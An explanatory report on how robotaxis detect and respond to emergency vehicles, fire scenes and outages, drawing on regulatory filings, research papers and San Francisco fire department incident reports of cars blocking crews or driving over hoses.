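# Autonomous vehicles at emergency scenes, disasters and infrastructure outages

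## How a robotaxi drives, stops and asks for help

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver inside. Passengers order it by phone, and onboard software drives it. California issued its first permit for driverless passenger service in June 2021. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) reports that this service averaged fewer than 10,000 miles a quarter until late 2022. In the three months to May 2024, it covered more than two million miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo alone drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of them with no rider aboard.

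As robotaxis spread to more streets, more of them end up near fires, crashes, floods and power cuts. They have driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and stood still in large numbers when traffic lights went dark. Most of these incidents are hard to understand without knowing how the cars drive and what happens when the software's confidence is low.

### Who runs them

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. The company's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that it had 3,000 vehicles and provided over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. By October the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000, and Waymo was aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), which cites a report by the news site Semafor based on unnamed sources. UA.News' *Waymo opens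 robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reports that weekly paid rides had passed 500,000 earlier in the year and that Waymo was in 15 markets by December.

*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduced a Bloomberg estimate in September that put more than 1,200 of the cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and more than 50 each in Houston and Orlando. Hubbard estimates that California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week that month. A fault in San Francisco therefore occurs in the country's largest group of these cars.

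Zoox, which Amazon owns, and Tesla run smaller services. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Zoox uses a purpose-built car with no equipment for a human driver. It lacks even windshield wipers and a speedometer, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal that still needed a vote. At that point, Zoox held a California pilot permit, which allows a company to carry passengers but not charge them. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service provided more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, according to a figure the company reported over a year ago, in October 2025.

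This report covers Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that held California's first driverless permits, only as history because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. After one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the state suspended its permits and Cruise agreed to pay a $112,500 penalty for failing to give the utilities commission complete information promptly, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

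### One trip through the system

Suppose a passenger orders a ride across San Francisco. As the car pulls out, cameras record the street, radar measures the distance and speed of what is around, and lidar does a similar job with pulses of laser light, building up a three-dimensional picture. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, describe the traditional chain of software that follows:

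- Perception software picks out the objects in the sensor data and labels them: a cyclist, a parked van, a red light.
- Prediction software estimates where each moving object is about to go.
- Planning software works out a path for the car that avoids those objects and obeys traffic law.
- Control software turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

The whole chain runs many times a second. The software also computes a confidence level for its labels, its forecasts and its plan. Low confidence can make a car slow down for something a human driver would hardly notice, or make it stop.

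Operators disclose little about which of these stages learn from data and which follow hand-written rules. In the usual design, engineers train neural networks on recorded driving to detect and predict, and write at least some of the planner's rules by hand. Many operators, including Waymo, also give the car a detailed map made in advance. In a filing to the utilities commission, Waymo (2026) states that it designed its cars to treat a dark signal (a traffic light without power) as a four-way stop, as California requires of human drivers. It does not say in the filing whether a programmer wrote that behaviour or a network learned it.

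Whether a behaviour comes from a written rule, a map or a learned component affects how easily engineers can correct it. They can read and change a rule, and can redraw a map in an afternoon. With a learned component, they mostly have to test how it behaves in unusual scenes, which Tandon and colleagues point out are poorly represented in training data. They add that the traditional chain has no explicit place for human authority. A police officer who waves traffic through a red light temporarily overrides the usual traffic rules. Human drivers recognise this from the uniform and the gesture. The software has to distinguish the officer from an ordinary pedestrian and then follow the hand signal instead of the light.

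Some developers are moving towards end-to-end models, in which one large network turns sensor data into a driving plan without separately built stages. Tesla describes its software this way, and Waymo has published research on the approach. Such a network might pick up on cues that nobody thought to label, such as other drivers slowing down near a crash. But it probably also makes it harder to tell which part went wrong after an incident, which is already difficult. Tandon and colleagues had to make informed guesses when they sorted a dozen or so public incidents into failures of perception, planning or control, because they worked from news stories and official records rather than the cars' own logs.

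### Where the design ends

SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, provides the terms for describing the limits of these systems. It defines an *automated driving system* as the hardware and software that together do all of the driving, on a sustained basis, within set conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission quotes a similar definition of an autonomous vehicle from state law, which requires the technology to be capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person."

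The set conditions are the *operational design domain*: the places, road types, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which the developer designed the system to drive. A domain can grow as a company gains confidence, but it can also shrink suddenly. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the vehicles, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in all markets where they were available (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). A company spokesperson said the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

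Freeways are easy to exclude from a robotaxi's domain because their locations are known. Emergencies are much harder to exclude because they can happen on streets inside the domain. A residential street can be inside the domain at noon and have a burning house and hoses across the road five minutes later, with no change to the map. Unless someone outside alerts the system, it has to detect from its own sensors that the street no longer matches the conditions it was designed for.

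SAE defines the *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state to which the system brings the car, to reduce the risk of a crash, when it cannot or should not continue the trip. The *fallback* is the manoeuvre that gets it there. Typically the car slows, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights. People often use "minimal risk condition" for both the state and the manoeuvre (Tandon and colleagues do), but it is useful to separate them because a car can reach the required state in a bad place. The California Public Utilities Commission describes the stop as "ideally safely pulled over out of traffic, but sometimes in an active travel lane." Either stop meets the definition, which is about the risk of a crash, but a stopped car can also do harm without a crash.

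California's regulations define the trigger more narrowly. They describe a low-risk condition that the vehicle resorts to when the driving system fails, or when a human driver fails to take over on request. A car that has stopped because its software can't determine how to handle an intersection has not clearly failed, since it may just be waiting for a reply to a request for help.

### Advice from a distance

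A robotaxi gets help through *remote assistance*. A person at an operations centre looks at what the car's sensors show and answers a question or suggests a path, while the automated driving system keeps doing the driving. According to Waymo, the car can often handle an intersection with a dark traffic signal alone, but the software sometimes sends a request to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. The car then waits until an agent responds, which Waymo says "usually happens promptly."

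In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over the network, so any lag in the connection delays the steering. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) quotes a company statement that Waymo's agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle." The one exception is Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which manages crashes and safety incidents and could move a stopped vehicle.

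In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven operators, including Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, with questions about their remote staff. In the report that followed, his office described the job much as the companies do, saying that the remote operator gives approvals or clarifications in confusing situations while the driving system stays responsible for the driving. Philip Koopman, a longtime critic of the industry's safety claims, thinks this description is evasive. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he writes that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that people should ask whether the car and the remote assistant together are safe enough.

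As the companies point out, the car still keeps its lane and brakes for pedestrians if the connection cuts in and out while a remote agent is giving advice. It is much less clear whether the agent or the software makes the decisions. An agent who wrongly confirms that the way is clear can send a car somewhere it should not go, unless the software rejects the advice. Every company told Senator Markey that its system would ignore dangerous advice, but his office doubts this and cites a federal crash investigation involving a Waymo car. His office also found that the delay between car and agent varied across companies, and concluded that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.

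Both sides' descriptions imply that a car stopped in front of a fire station may need help from a person elsewhere to get moving again, and that there are far fewer such people than cars. If remote help fails, the operator has to send somebody to drive the car away or tow it, which is called *manual retrieval*.

### Counting the stops

To learn how often cars get stuck, regulatory staff initially proposed in May 2023 that operators report every time a car entered a "minimal risk condition", an existing term. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox objected that the state requires this feature and that many of these events don't indicate a problem. They wanted to count only the cars that needed manual retrieval. San Francisco's transport agencies, by contrast, suggested that even a report of every call for remote assistance could be useful.

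The California Public Utilities Commission created its own term, *stoppage event*, instead of adopting either side's measure. A stoppage event occurs when a car has stopped, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays stopped for a specified time. Outside assistance includes everything from remote guidance to a firefighter driving the car. Ordinary stops at red lights, for other road users or for passengers do not count. Operators must file a separate report on each event of two minutes or more in passenger service, and they include events of 30 seconds or more in monthly totals for the fleet. Waymo restates the two-minute definition in its filing.

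The clock starts when the wheels stop, even if the stop is routine at first. A car that waits 50 seconds at a red light and then sits for another 75 because the software needs help is counted as stopped for 125 seconds, and the stop goes into the reports.

Waymo has objected to the definition since before the commission adopted it. The company argues that nobody can be certain a car needed remote help to proceed unless an expert reviews each case by hand. It adds that a count can also include cars stopped in a traffic jam or behind another stationary vehicle. This seems right as far as it goes. "Cannot proceed" is a claim about what would have happened without help, and there is usually no record of that. The count therefore probably overstates how often the software is stuck.

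The objection is stronger against using the number to score the technology than against using it to measure obstruction. It doesn't help an ambulance crew behind a stationary car that the car would eventually have moved by itself. The crew would care where the car stood, and the commission asks for that too. For each two-minute event, the operator must state, among other things, whether the car blocked a travel lane or the way in or out of a fire station, and whether it stood in the path of responders with lights and sirens on or inside the perimeter of an emergency scene.

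Remote help is routine. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in California between July and September 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Most of these stops presumably bothered nobody, but we can't tell from the total how long they lasted or what was behind the car.

### What an emergency asks of the car

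To handle an emergency well, a robotaxi has to notice that something is unusual from cues such as flashing lights, a siren, smoke, a hose or a person waving. It then has to do something safe, which might mean stopping or getting out of the way. People also have to be able to communicate with it, including remote staff on a data link and a police officer at the car window who needs it moved immediately.

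On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, wrote to developers about cars that had failed to notice emergency scenes or had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reports that he called such failures a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases." According to Axios, the companies can either improve the software until it can handle such scenes or employ more remote emergency staff who can get cars out of the way quickly.

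## Detecting emergency vehicles and emergency scenes

Morrison's letter covered two different failures. A robotaxi has to notice a moving fire engine or ambulance and get out of its path. It also has to recognise a street where firefighters or police are already working, and then stay out or follow their directions. The first task is probably easier, because a moving fire engine is one large object with a siren and lights designed to attract attention, while an emergency scene may consist of a strip of tape, a hose and somebody waving.

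### Locating a siren

Sound bends and bounces round corners far better than light, so a siren is often the first sign of a fire engine on a cross street. Developers therefore fit microphones to the outside of the car. The software first has to decide whether a sound is a siren. Typically it splits the recording into short slices, measures the energy at each pitch, and passes the result to a neural network trained to recognise the rising and falling pattern of sirens.

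The direction comes from the tiny delay between microphones. If two microphones sit a distance *d* apart across the roof, and the siren is at an angle *θ* from straight ahead, the sound reaches the nearer one earlier by

Δt = d × sin θ / c

where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. With microphones one metre apart, a siren directly to the right gives a delay of 2.9 milliseconds, and one 30 degrees to the right gives 1.5. Software finds the delay by sliding one recording along the other until the two match. A single pair of microphones can't separate front from back, because a siren 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead produces the same delay as one 30 degrees to the right of straight behind. The car therefore needs more than two.

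The formula assumes that the sound travels in a straight line. In a street of tall buildings, the corner building may block the direct path. The loudest sound then reflects off a facade across the road, and the formula gives the direction of the facade instead of the siren. Wind noise and a second siren also make the direction harder to determine, and loudness is a poor guide to distance. Microphones are almost useless at a scene where the crew has parked and switched the siren off.

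Operators have published little about how often their cars fail to detect a siren or misjudge its location. Most of the evidence comes from emergency crews who saw a car fail to yield but could not tell whether its software had detected the siren.

### Recognising flashing lights

Camera-based software has to find the vehicle and then determine whether its lights are flashing. The second step takes several frames, because the lights may be off in any single frame. It also has to distinguish an ambulance's lights from a tow truck's, or from a reflection in a shop window. Lidar and radar don't register the colour of a light.

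Flashing lights can also make it harder for a camera system to detect the car carrying them. In *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues started from 16 crashes in which Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic with a red and blue light bar, which was off for 15 seconds and on for another 15. They ran the frames through widely used open-source object detectors. The confidence score for "car" stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4. In the most extreme pair of frames they show, the same detector scored the car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Driving software ignores detections below some threshold, so it could briefly miss a car with scores like these.

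Feldman and colleagues think the cause is flare, stray light that scatters in the lens and changes the car's colours in the image. In one test the confidence scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor aimed at the lamp in a laboratory recorded the same rhythm. The problem occurred mainly in the dark. In a series of videos shot as evening fell, one detector's lowest score for the car dropped from 0.95 in bright light to 0.59 in the dark. A red and blue set of lamps pushed that detector's score below 0.4 in about a fifth of frames, while a blue set had little effect. Tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, did not make up for the missed detections.

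To address this, the researchers combined the original detector with a copy retrained on images of flashing lights, and added a filter to remove flare. On two of the detectors, this raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33, and the system still processed 30 to 50 frames a second.

Feldman and colleagues tested standalone models on footage from driver-assistance cameras. They had no access to Tesla's own detectors and tested no robotaxis. A robotaxi should still get strong lidar and radar returns from a parked fire engine when its cameras fail to detect it, so the result doesn't show that a robotaxi would hit one. The effect might matter more for identifying the fire engine and its lights, which only the cameras can do.

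### Predicting a vehicle that breaks the rules

Once the software has detected a fire engine, it has to forecast where the engine will go. Prediction models learn from ordinary traffic, in which vehicles mostly keep to their lanes and stop at red lights. A fire engine on a call may leave its lane or run a red light. Drivers around it brake, pull over or move aside, so forecasts for them can also be wrong.

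*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to test how well seven published models predict the movement of traffic that includes an emergency vehicle. In its seven situations, the emergency vehicle ran red lights and stop signs, passed between two queues, or drove on the shoulder. The models forecast every vehicle's position over the next five seconds. The best model had an average error of 1.88 metres, compared with 1.44 metres for a simple rule that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction.

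The learned models did worst at a stop-sign intersection with crossing traffic, where they were off by 4.82 metres on average, more than the width of a lane. They were off by 1.94 metres when the emergency vehicle only used the shoulder. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is how other traffic reacts, more than the emergency vehicle's own unusual movements.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The team recorded only one episode of each situation, and the hardest one had the fewest samples. It used the released models without retraining them on the simulator. It also didn't test them on the same streets without an emergency, although the simulator allows this. Some of the error may therefore come from the unfamiliar setting rather than the sirens.

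The same study tested four lidar-based detectors. Their average score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.42 when traffic was making way and 0.62 when the emergency vehicle ran a red light. But the simulated sensors were on the emergency vehicle, and the scoring treated that vehicle as another car. The scores therefore measure how well detectors can pick out jumbled traffic using sensors on an emergency vehicle, not whether a robotaxi would recognise the emergency vehicle.

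The researchers also asked five general-purpose models that take in both images and text to label 105 videos as normal, near miss or collision. The most accurate model scored 70 percent by labelling every video normal. Only one model identified any collisions, and about 94 percent of its collision labels were wrong. Companies that want to use such models to interpret unusual scenes would need much better ones, though those tested were small open models that no operator had trained to drive.

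Even with a correct forecast, the car must still decide what to do. *DriveCombo* (2026), a set of questions that tests AI models on traffic rules, includes one in which the only clues are a siren and red and blue lights. The correct answer is to slow down and pull over. The wrong answers include speeding up to get out of the way and yielding only when the ambulance is within five metres. Both of these would be reasonable if the car only had to avoid a crash.

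### The Cruise collision of August 2023

On August 17, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a fire truck responding to an emergency collided in San Francisco's Tenderloin district, sending the car's passenger to hospital. Hetzner (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets* that the crash came days after state regulators lifted limits on Cruise's and Waymo's services over the city's objections.

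Greg Dieterich, who ran Cruise's San Francisco operation, gave the company's explanation the next day. He wrote that the car's attempt to chart the truck's path was "complicated by the fact that the emergency vehicle was in the oncoming lane." The truck had moved there to get past a red light.

If this explanation is accurate, the failure was at least partly one of prediction. The system was trying to predict the truck's path, so it had presumably detected the truck by some point. A forecast based on vehicles staying in their lanes and obeying signals would have put the truck in the wrong place or had it stopping at the light. It is unclear from the explanation how early the car detected the siren and whether it could still have stopped at that point.

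A car at 25 miles an hour needs about two seconds of hard braking to stop, and in that time a truck at the same speed covers more than 20 metres. Where buildings stand close to the street, cameras and lidar can't detect a truck 20 metres back from the corner, so the siren may be the only warning that comes early enough. The sound gives a rough direction at best and doesn't show which lane the truck is in. A cautious system would slow down at a green light whenever it detected a siren it couldn't locate, as many human drivers do, but it would then often slow down for sirens two streets away.

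Hetzner called the oncoming lane "little excuse", because emergency vehicles may break traffic laws on a call and the industry had known for years that it had to handle this. That criticism seems fair. San Francisco Fire Department crews had also described a very similar near miss two months earlier, in one of the *Unusual Occurrence* reports they filed between April 2022 and August 2023. On June 11, 2023, Truck 3 was crossing Leavenworth Street against a red light with its lights and siren on. Drivers in the left and right lanes had stopped, but a Cruise car in the centre lane did not slow until it had entered the intersection, and it stopped a few feet from the truck's rear wheels. The reporting officer thought that any vehicle on that street had had plenty of time to react.

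After the August crash, Cruise agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet at once while the state investigated.

### Cars that detected the lights and froze

Waymo's cars also appear in the fire department's reports on yielding. On March 21, 2023, a Waymo turned left across the path of a battalion chief who had his lights and siren on, and stopped directly in front of him for about a minute. Later the same day, another Waymo moved right to let him by on Dolores Street, then turned back sharply towards his vehicle as he passed. That August, a Waymo at a stop sign started and stopped three times in front of Truck 12, whose driver had to swerve into the oncoming lane.

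Several crews found that they could get a stuck car moving by switching their lights off, which suggests that not all of these incidents were failures to detect. In June 2023, a Waymo stopped on Interstate 280 when a fire engine came up with its lights on, and the crew turned them off so that it would drive on. In August, a police officer at a crash turned off the warning lights and moved the patrol car that was shielding the scene, so that a Cruise car could "reset". Two weeks later, another Cruise car kept Truck 12 inside its station until the crew turned off all the lights. On August 11, turning off the lights didn't work, and Truck 12 had to drive over construction cones to get past.

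In these cases the driving systems had very probably detected the lights. Stopping was the wrong response, or at least an incomplete one, because a vehicle yielding to a siren should pull to the kerb rather than block the lane. One firefighter told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the cars "just stop dead in the middle of the road." Better detectors alone wouldn't have prevented these stops, and might have made them more common.

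The reports are limited as evidence. Crews wrote them when something went wrong, often in the middle of the night and without a licence plate number, and nobody has matched them against the cars' own logs. They also describe software that is now three or four years old, and Cruise no longer exists as a robotaxi company. In a June 2023 Los Angeles Times story, which Firehouse reprinted as *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, Cruise pointed to its safety record and said it discussed specific incidents with first responders, and Waymo stressed how much detail it shares about its performance. Still, dozens of officers who had no reason to coordinate described much the same behaviour.

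### Tape, hoses and wires

One of the reports describes a windstorm on March 21, 2023, when falling trees brought down overhead wires that power the city's trolleybuses. A fire crew closed a block of Clay Street with caution tape and sandwich boards, but two Cruise cars drove through the tape. A low-hanging wire caught on their rooftop equipment, and they continued uphill through a second line of tape until the wire pulled tight and they stopped. The transit agency had already cut the power. The officer noted that the cars had dragged the wire for half a block and shown no sign of detecting it.

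Thin objects are hard for lidar to detect. The simulated lidar that Zhu and colleagues used spreads 64 beams over 30 degrees vertically, so at 30 metres neighbouring beams are about 25 centimetres apart. Caution tape is about 8 centimetres wide, so the beams pass above or below it along most of its length, and a wire is thinner still. Robotaxis often carry denser lidar, as well as cameras that can pick out the tape's colour. But the software must also have learned that the tape means the road is closed, even though a car could easily push through it.

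A hose lies low on the road, where it can look like a speed bump or harmless debris. It matters a great deal if it is charged, meaning full of water under pressure, because firefighters at the other end may depend on it. Crews described several encounters:

- In June 2022 a driverless car came to a complete stop in front of large charged hoses at a working fire, then accelerated to 10 or 15 miles an hour and drove over them.
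- In January 2023 a Cruise car stopped between a fire engine and its crew, on top of their hose, and stayed there for at least five minutes.
- In April 2023 a Cruise car stopped at the cones round a hose drill, then drove into the work area and through the jet of water.
- In May 2023 a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose and a valve outside a fire station. A senior officer put the damage at several thousand dollars.

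In two of those incidents, a car stopped at the right place and then drove on. The software may have detected an obstacle and then judged it passable, or a remote assistant who couldn't make out the hose on a screen may have approved the path, and the crews had no way to tell which.

A flare also failed to stop a Waymo at the house explosion of February 9, 2023, which killed a person in the city's Sunset District. Police body-camera footage obtained by Mission Local shows the car inching towards a charged hose. An officer shouted at it to stay and lit a flare in front of it, but the car kept moving through the smoke. Officers eventually got it into park in the middle of the intersection, where it served as a barricade. Smoke is itself difficult to handle because it scatters light. If the software treats the sensor returns from smoke as a solid object, the car stops unnecessarily, but if it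 filters them out as noise, it may also filter out a real object.

### Hand signals and the question of authority

People at the scene usually try to direct a car by waving. On April 26, 2023, a fire officer on Pine Street wanted a Cruise car to leave the space behind an engine so that a ladder truck could use that space. He waved his arms and walked towards the car from the kerb side to make it go round, but it made the problem worse by moving forward to within about six feet of the engine.

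In June a Waymo stopped for firefighters who were holding back traffic while a truck reversed into its station, then tried twice to drive round them. A week later, a fire engine driver stood in front of another Waymo to keep it off a charged hose. It crept forward, did not respond to his voice, drove over the chock he put under its tyre, and made a U-turn.

The cars were behaving as if a person in the road were an obstacle. A car that stops for an obstacle appears to be obeying the person for the first few seconds, but it will usually then try to drive around them, which is what the person is trying to prevent.

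If an autonomous vehicle obeyed everyone who waved, any prankster could direct it, so it has to work out who is entitled to give instructions. Besides the uniform, Tandon and colleagues list barricades and flashing lights among the cues human drivers use, and they argue that the cars should also understand spoken instructions. But authority depends on the situation, and a construction worker with a sign can stop traffic beside a work zone but nowhere else. Sometimes nobody gives an instruction. When a vehicle was burning on Silver Avenue in August 2023, approaching drivers made U-turns on their own, while a Cruise car drove quickly over the fire hose.

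The meaning of a patrol car's flashing lights depends on the situation. If the car is behind you, they mean pull over. If it is on the shoulder, they mean slow down or move over as you pass. They can also mean stay back, as in a *traffic break*, when patrol cars slow or hold all the traffic behind them while somebody clears the road ahead. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared.

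A driverless Waymo tried to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break but did not get past the officers. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video of the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitating, before an officer steered into the gap. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers used their vehicles to block the car, which then stayed behind with the rest of the traffic. There were no collisions, and the Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo.

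A traffic break has no tape or cones. Software that looks for free space detects some slow vehicles with empty road beyond them. But the Highway Patrol uses traffic breaks routinely, and most drivers who have never seen one quickly understand that they shouldn't overtake a line of police cars.

Other recent cases suggest this was not an isolated incident. Police1 also mentions a Waymo that drove through a standoff in Los Angeles the previous December while officers held a suspect at gunpoint. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, a passenger says his car sped through a freeway construction zone in May 2026 with police in pursuit. This is one frightened man's account, though he filmed part of the ride.

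California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited the traffic break when it barred Waymo from freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to both emergency vehicles and construction zones. In its statement to CBS News, Waymo mentioned only the construction zones.

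### Functional insufficiency, and whether these scenes are rare

"Functional insufficiency", the phrase in Morrison's letter, is a technical term in ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles. The standard covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design isn't good enough for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts, such as a failed sensor.

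The standard distinguishes two ways this can happen. In an *insufficiency of specification*, the developers' description of what the system should do is incomplete or wrong, for example because nobody specified how to behave behind a traffic break. In a *performance insufficiency*, the description is adequate but the technology can't meet it, as when a detector loses track of a car because of glare from the car's light bar. A *triggering condition* is whatever in the surroundings exposes the weakness, such as flashing lights at night in the glare example.

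This definition makes no exception for failures with unusual triggers. Developers have to search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about, then reduce the risk from known ones until the remaining risk is reasonable. Risk depends partly on how often a situation occurs, which raises the question of whether Morrison was right to reject the "edge case" label.

Emergency scenes are fairly rare for a single driver but constant across a city. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the Los Angeles Times that her department answered 160,000 calls a year, or about 440 a day, according to Firehouse. Many of those calls would put only a parked ambulance in the street. But even if a car came across an active scene only once in 100,000 miles, which would take an average American driver more than seven years to cover, Waymo's cars would have come across about 330 scenes in the 33.3 million miles they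 drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is between three and four a day.

The companies' best reply is that emergency scenes may be common overall even though each kind is uncommon. A wire hanging at roof height across a hill is a different problem from a flare or a reversing fire truck, and a network may need many examples of each. Public data is short of such examples. When Feldman and colleagues wanted to train on emergency lights at night, they found that a standard set of 100,000 driving images lacked them, so they added artificial lights to about 27,500 night-time images and collected 243 YouTube videos of real ones. A large operator has far more footage of its own, but it still has to find the relevant minutes and label them correctly.

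Emergency scenes vary, which makes them harder to detect, but companies can still foresee them. By June 2022, firefighters had described a driverless car running over charged hoses, and by March 2023 they had described cars driving through caution tape. Under ISO 21448, these became known hazards as soon as the companies learned of them. The scenes also cluster in time. Mission Local found that the day with the most reports was March 21, 2023, when the windstorm brought down a record number of trees. Crews had the least time to deal with the cars on the day when street conditions were most unusual.

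## Stopped cars in the way of responders, and how they are moved

When a robotaxi's software can't work out what to do at an emergency scene, the car usually stops. Designers chose this fallback because a stationary car can't run into anything. The energy a car brings to a crash is

E = ½ × m × v²

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A two-tonne car carries about 125 kilojoules at 25 miles an hour, 5 kilojoules at 5 miles an hour, and none at rest. Braking also demands little of the technology. A car with a failed sensor can still brake, while almost any other manoeuvre depends on the sensors.

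Tandon and colleagues accept this reasoning for mechanical failures and for weather that degrades the sensors. But they point out that it assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Other drivers have to notice the car, slow down and go round it, which they can usually do on a wide street.

At 4:06 a.m. on April 5, 2022, Engine 12 was heading east on San Francisco's 17th Street to a working fire, with its lights and siren on. A refuse truck was stopped in its lane while the driver collected bins. The engine would normally have gone around the truck, but a Cruise car with nobody in it came up the opposite lane and stopped directly beside the truck. According to the San Francisco Fire Department report, the engine was "dead in the water" until the refuse driver ran back and moved his truck.

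Two stopped vehicles can block a street even if neither would block it alone. Suppose a street has seven metres of usable width, a refuse truck takes up 2.5 metres, a stopped car takes up two, and a fire engine with its mirrors needs three. The engine can pass either vehicle alone, but side by side they leave only 2.5 metres. If the car had stopped a few lengths further back, the engine could have pulled out round the truck and returned to its lane.

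The stop may well have been lawful. California drivers must pull to the right and stop for a siren, and the rule makes no exception for when a refuse truck blocks the rest of the road. A human driver would probably have backed up after noticing that the engine could not get through. One fire officer who read the report said he had long worried that two driverless cars would stop side by side at a red light and block an engine behind them because neither would cross the light.

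Crews also need empty road at the scene itself, partly because they slide ladders out of the back of a ladder truck. On consecutive days in August 2023, Cruise cars stopped within about ten feet and then six feet of one. Neither call was serious (one was for an overheated dryer). In July, Truck 5 reached an occupied apartment building on Post Street with fire blowing out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car with its hazard lights on blocked both positions from which the truck could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then moved the truck to the far side of the street from the fire. The car then drove off.

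### What a better fallback would risk

Tandon and colleagues argue that a car that stops is less likely to crash but may still block responders or fail to follow their instructions. Responders make decisions within seconds, but to override a stopped car they have to go through remote staff or take it over by hand, which adds to their work. The researchers want cars that recognise authority, take instructions and accept more remote guidance.

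They support this with eleven incidents or groups of incidents from 2022 to 2026, which they sort by the part of the driving system that seems to have failed. Seven involve control, six planning and five perception, and most fall into two of these categories. The labels are less useful for deciding what to fix than they seem. For example, about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 count as a control failure, but nothing in the description suggests that their steering or braking software failed.

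Tandon and colleagues' list is good evidence that cars stop in bad places, but much weaker evidence that they stop too readily. They looked for cases in which stopping or dealing with people went wrong, so the list can't include stops that prevented a crash, which rarely make the news. It also includes cars that should have stopped and didn't, such as those that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and one that drove away from police officers. One entry is a food delivery robot rather than a car.

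In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. According to the state's suspension order, the car stopped after the impact and then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. Tandon and colleagues cite the case as an example of a sudden stop that made things worse. It arguably supports the opposite conclusion, because staying stopped would have been safer than pulling over, the response that critics of stopping in the lane usually ask for.

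The fire department's reports describe milder cases of the same danger. In April 2023, a Cruise car edged towards a fire on Sacramento Street, close to firefighters and their hoses, until a crew member wedged blocks under a front tyre. In May, another stood behind a battalion chief's vehicle for 20 minutes, then pulled out and narrowly missed a firefighter who was putting gear away. Later that month, a third crept to within 18 inches of a fire engine's bumper. In July, a Waymo lurched forward a few feet and nearly hit a firefighter who was holding back traffic for a reversing truck.

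Even at 3 miles an hour, a car can run over the leg of someone crouching over a hose or pin them against an engine. The designers' formula is a poor guide to this danger because it treats these movements as almost harmless, since a car at that speed has under 2 percent of the energy it has at 25 miles an hour. One officer wrote that he would be uncomfortable with his crew working near a stationary Cruise car because he had seen the cars lurch unexpectedly.

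The car could instead follow instructions from people at the scene. Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.625 seconds. A car at 25 miles an hour covers seven metres in that time, which would be acceptable if the officer were standing well ahead. But the network was tested under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and nobody knows how well it would work in smoke or with a half-hidden officer. Spoken commands can also be incomplete or contradict each other. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the software to produce separate confidence estimates for the instruction and for the person's authority to give it.

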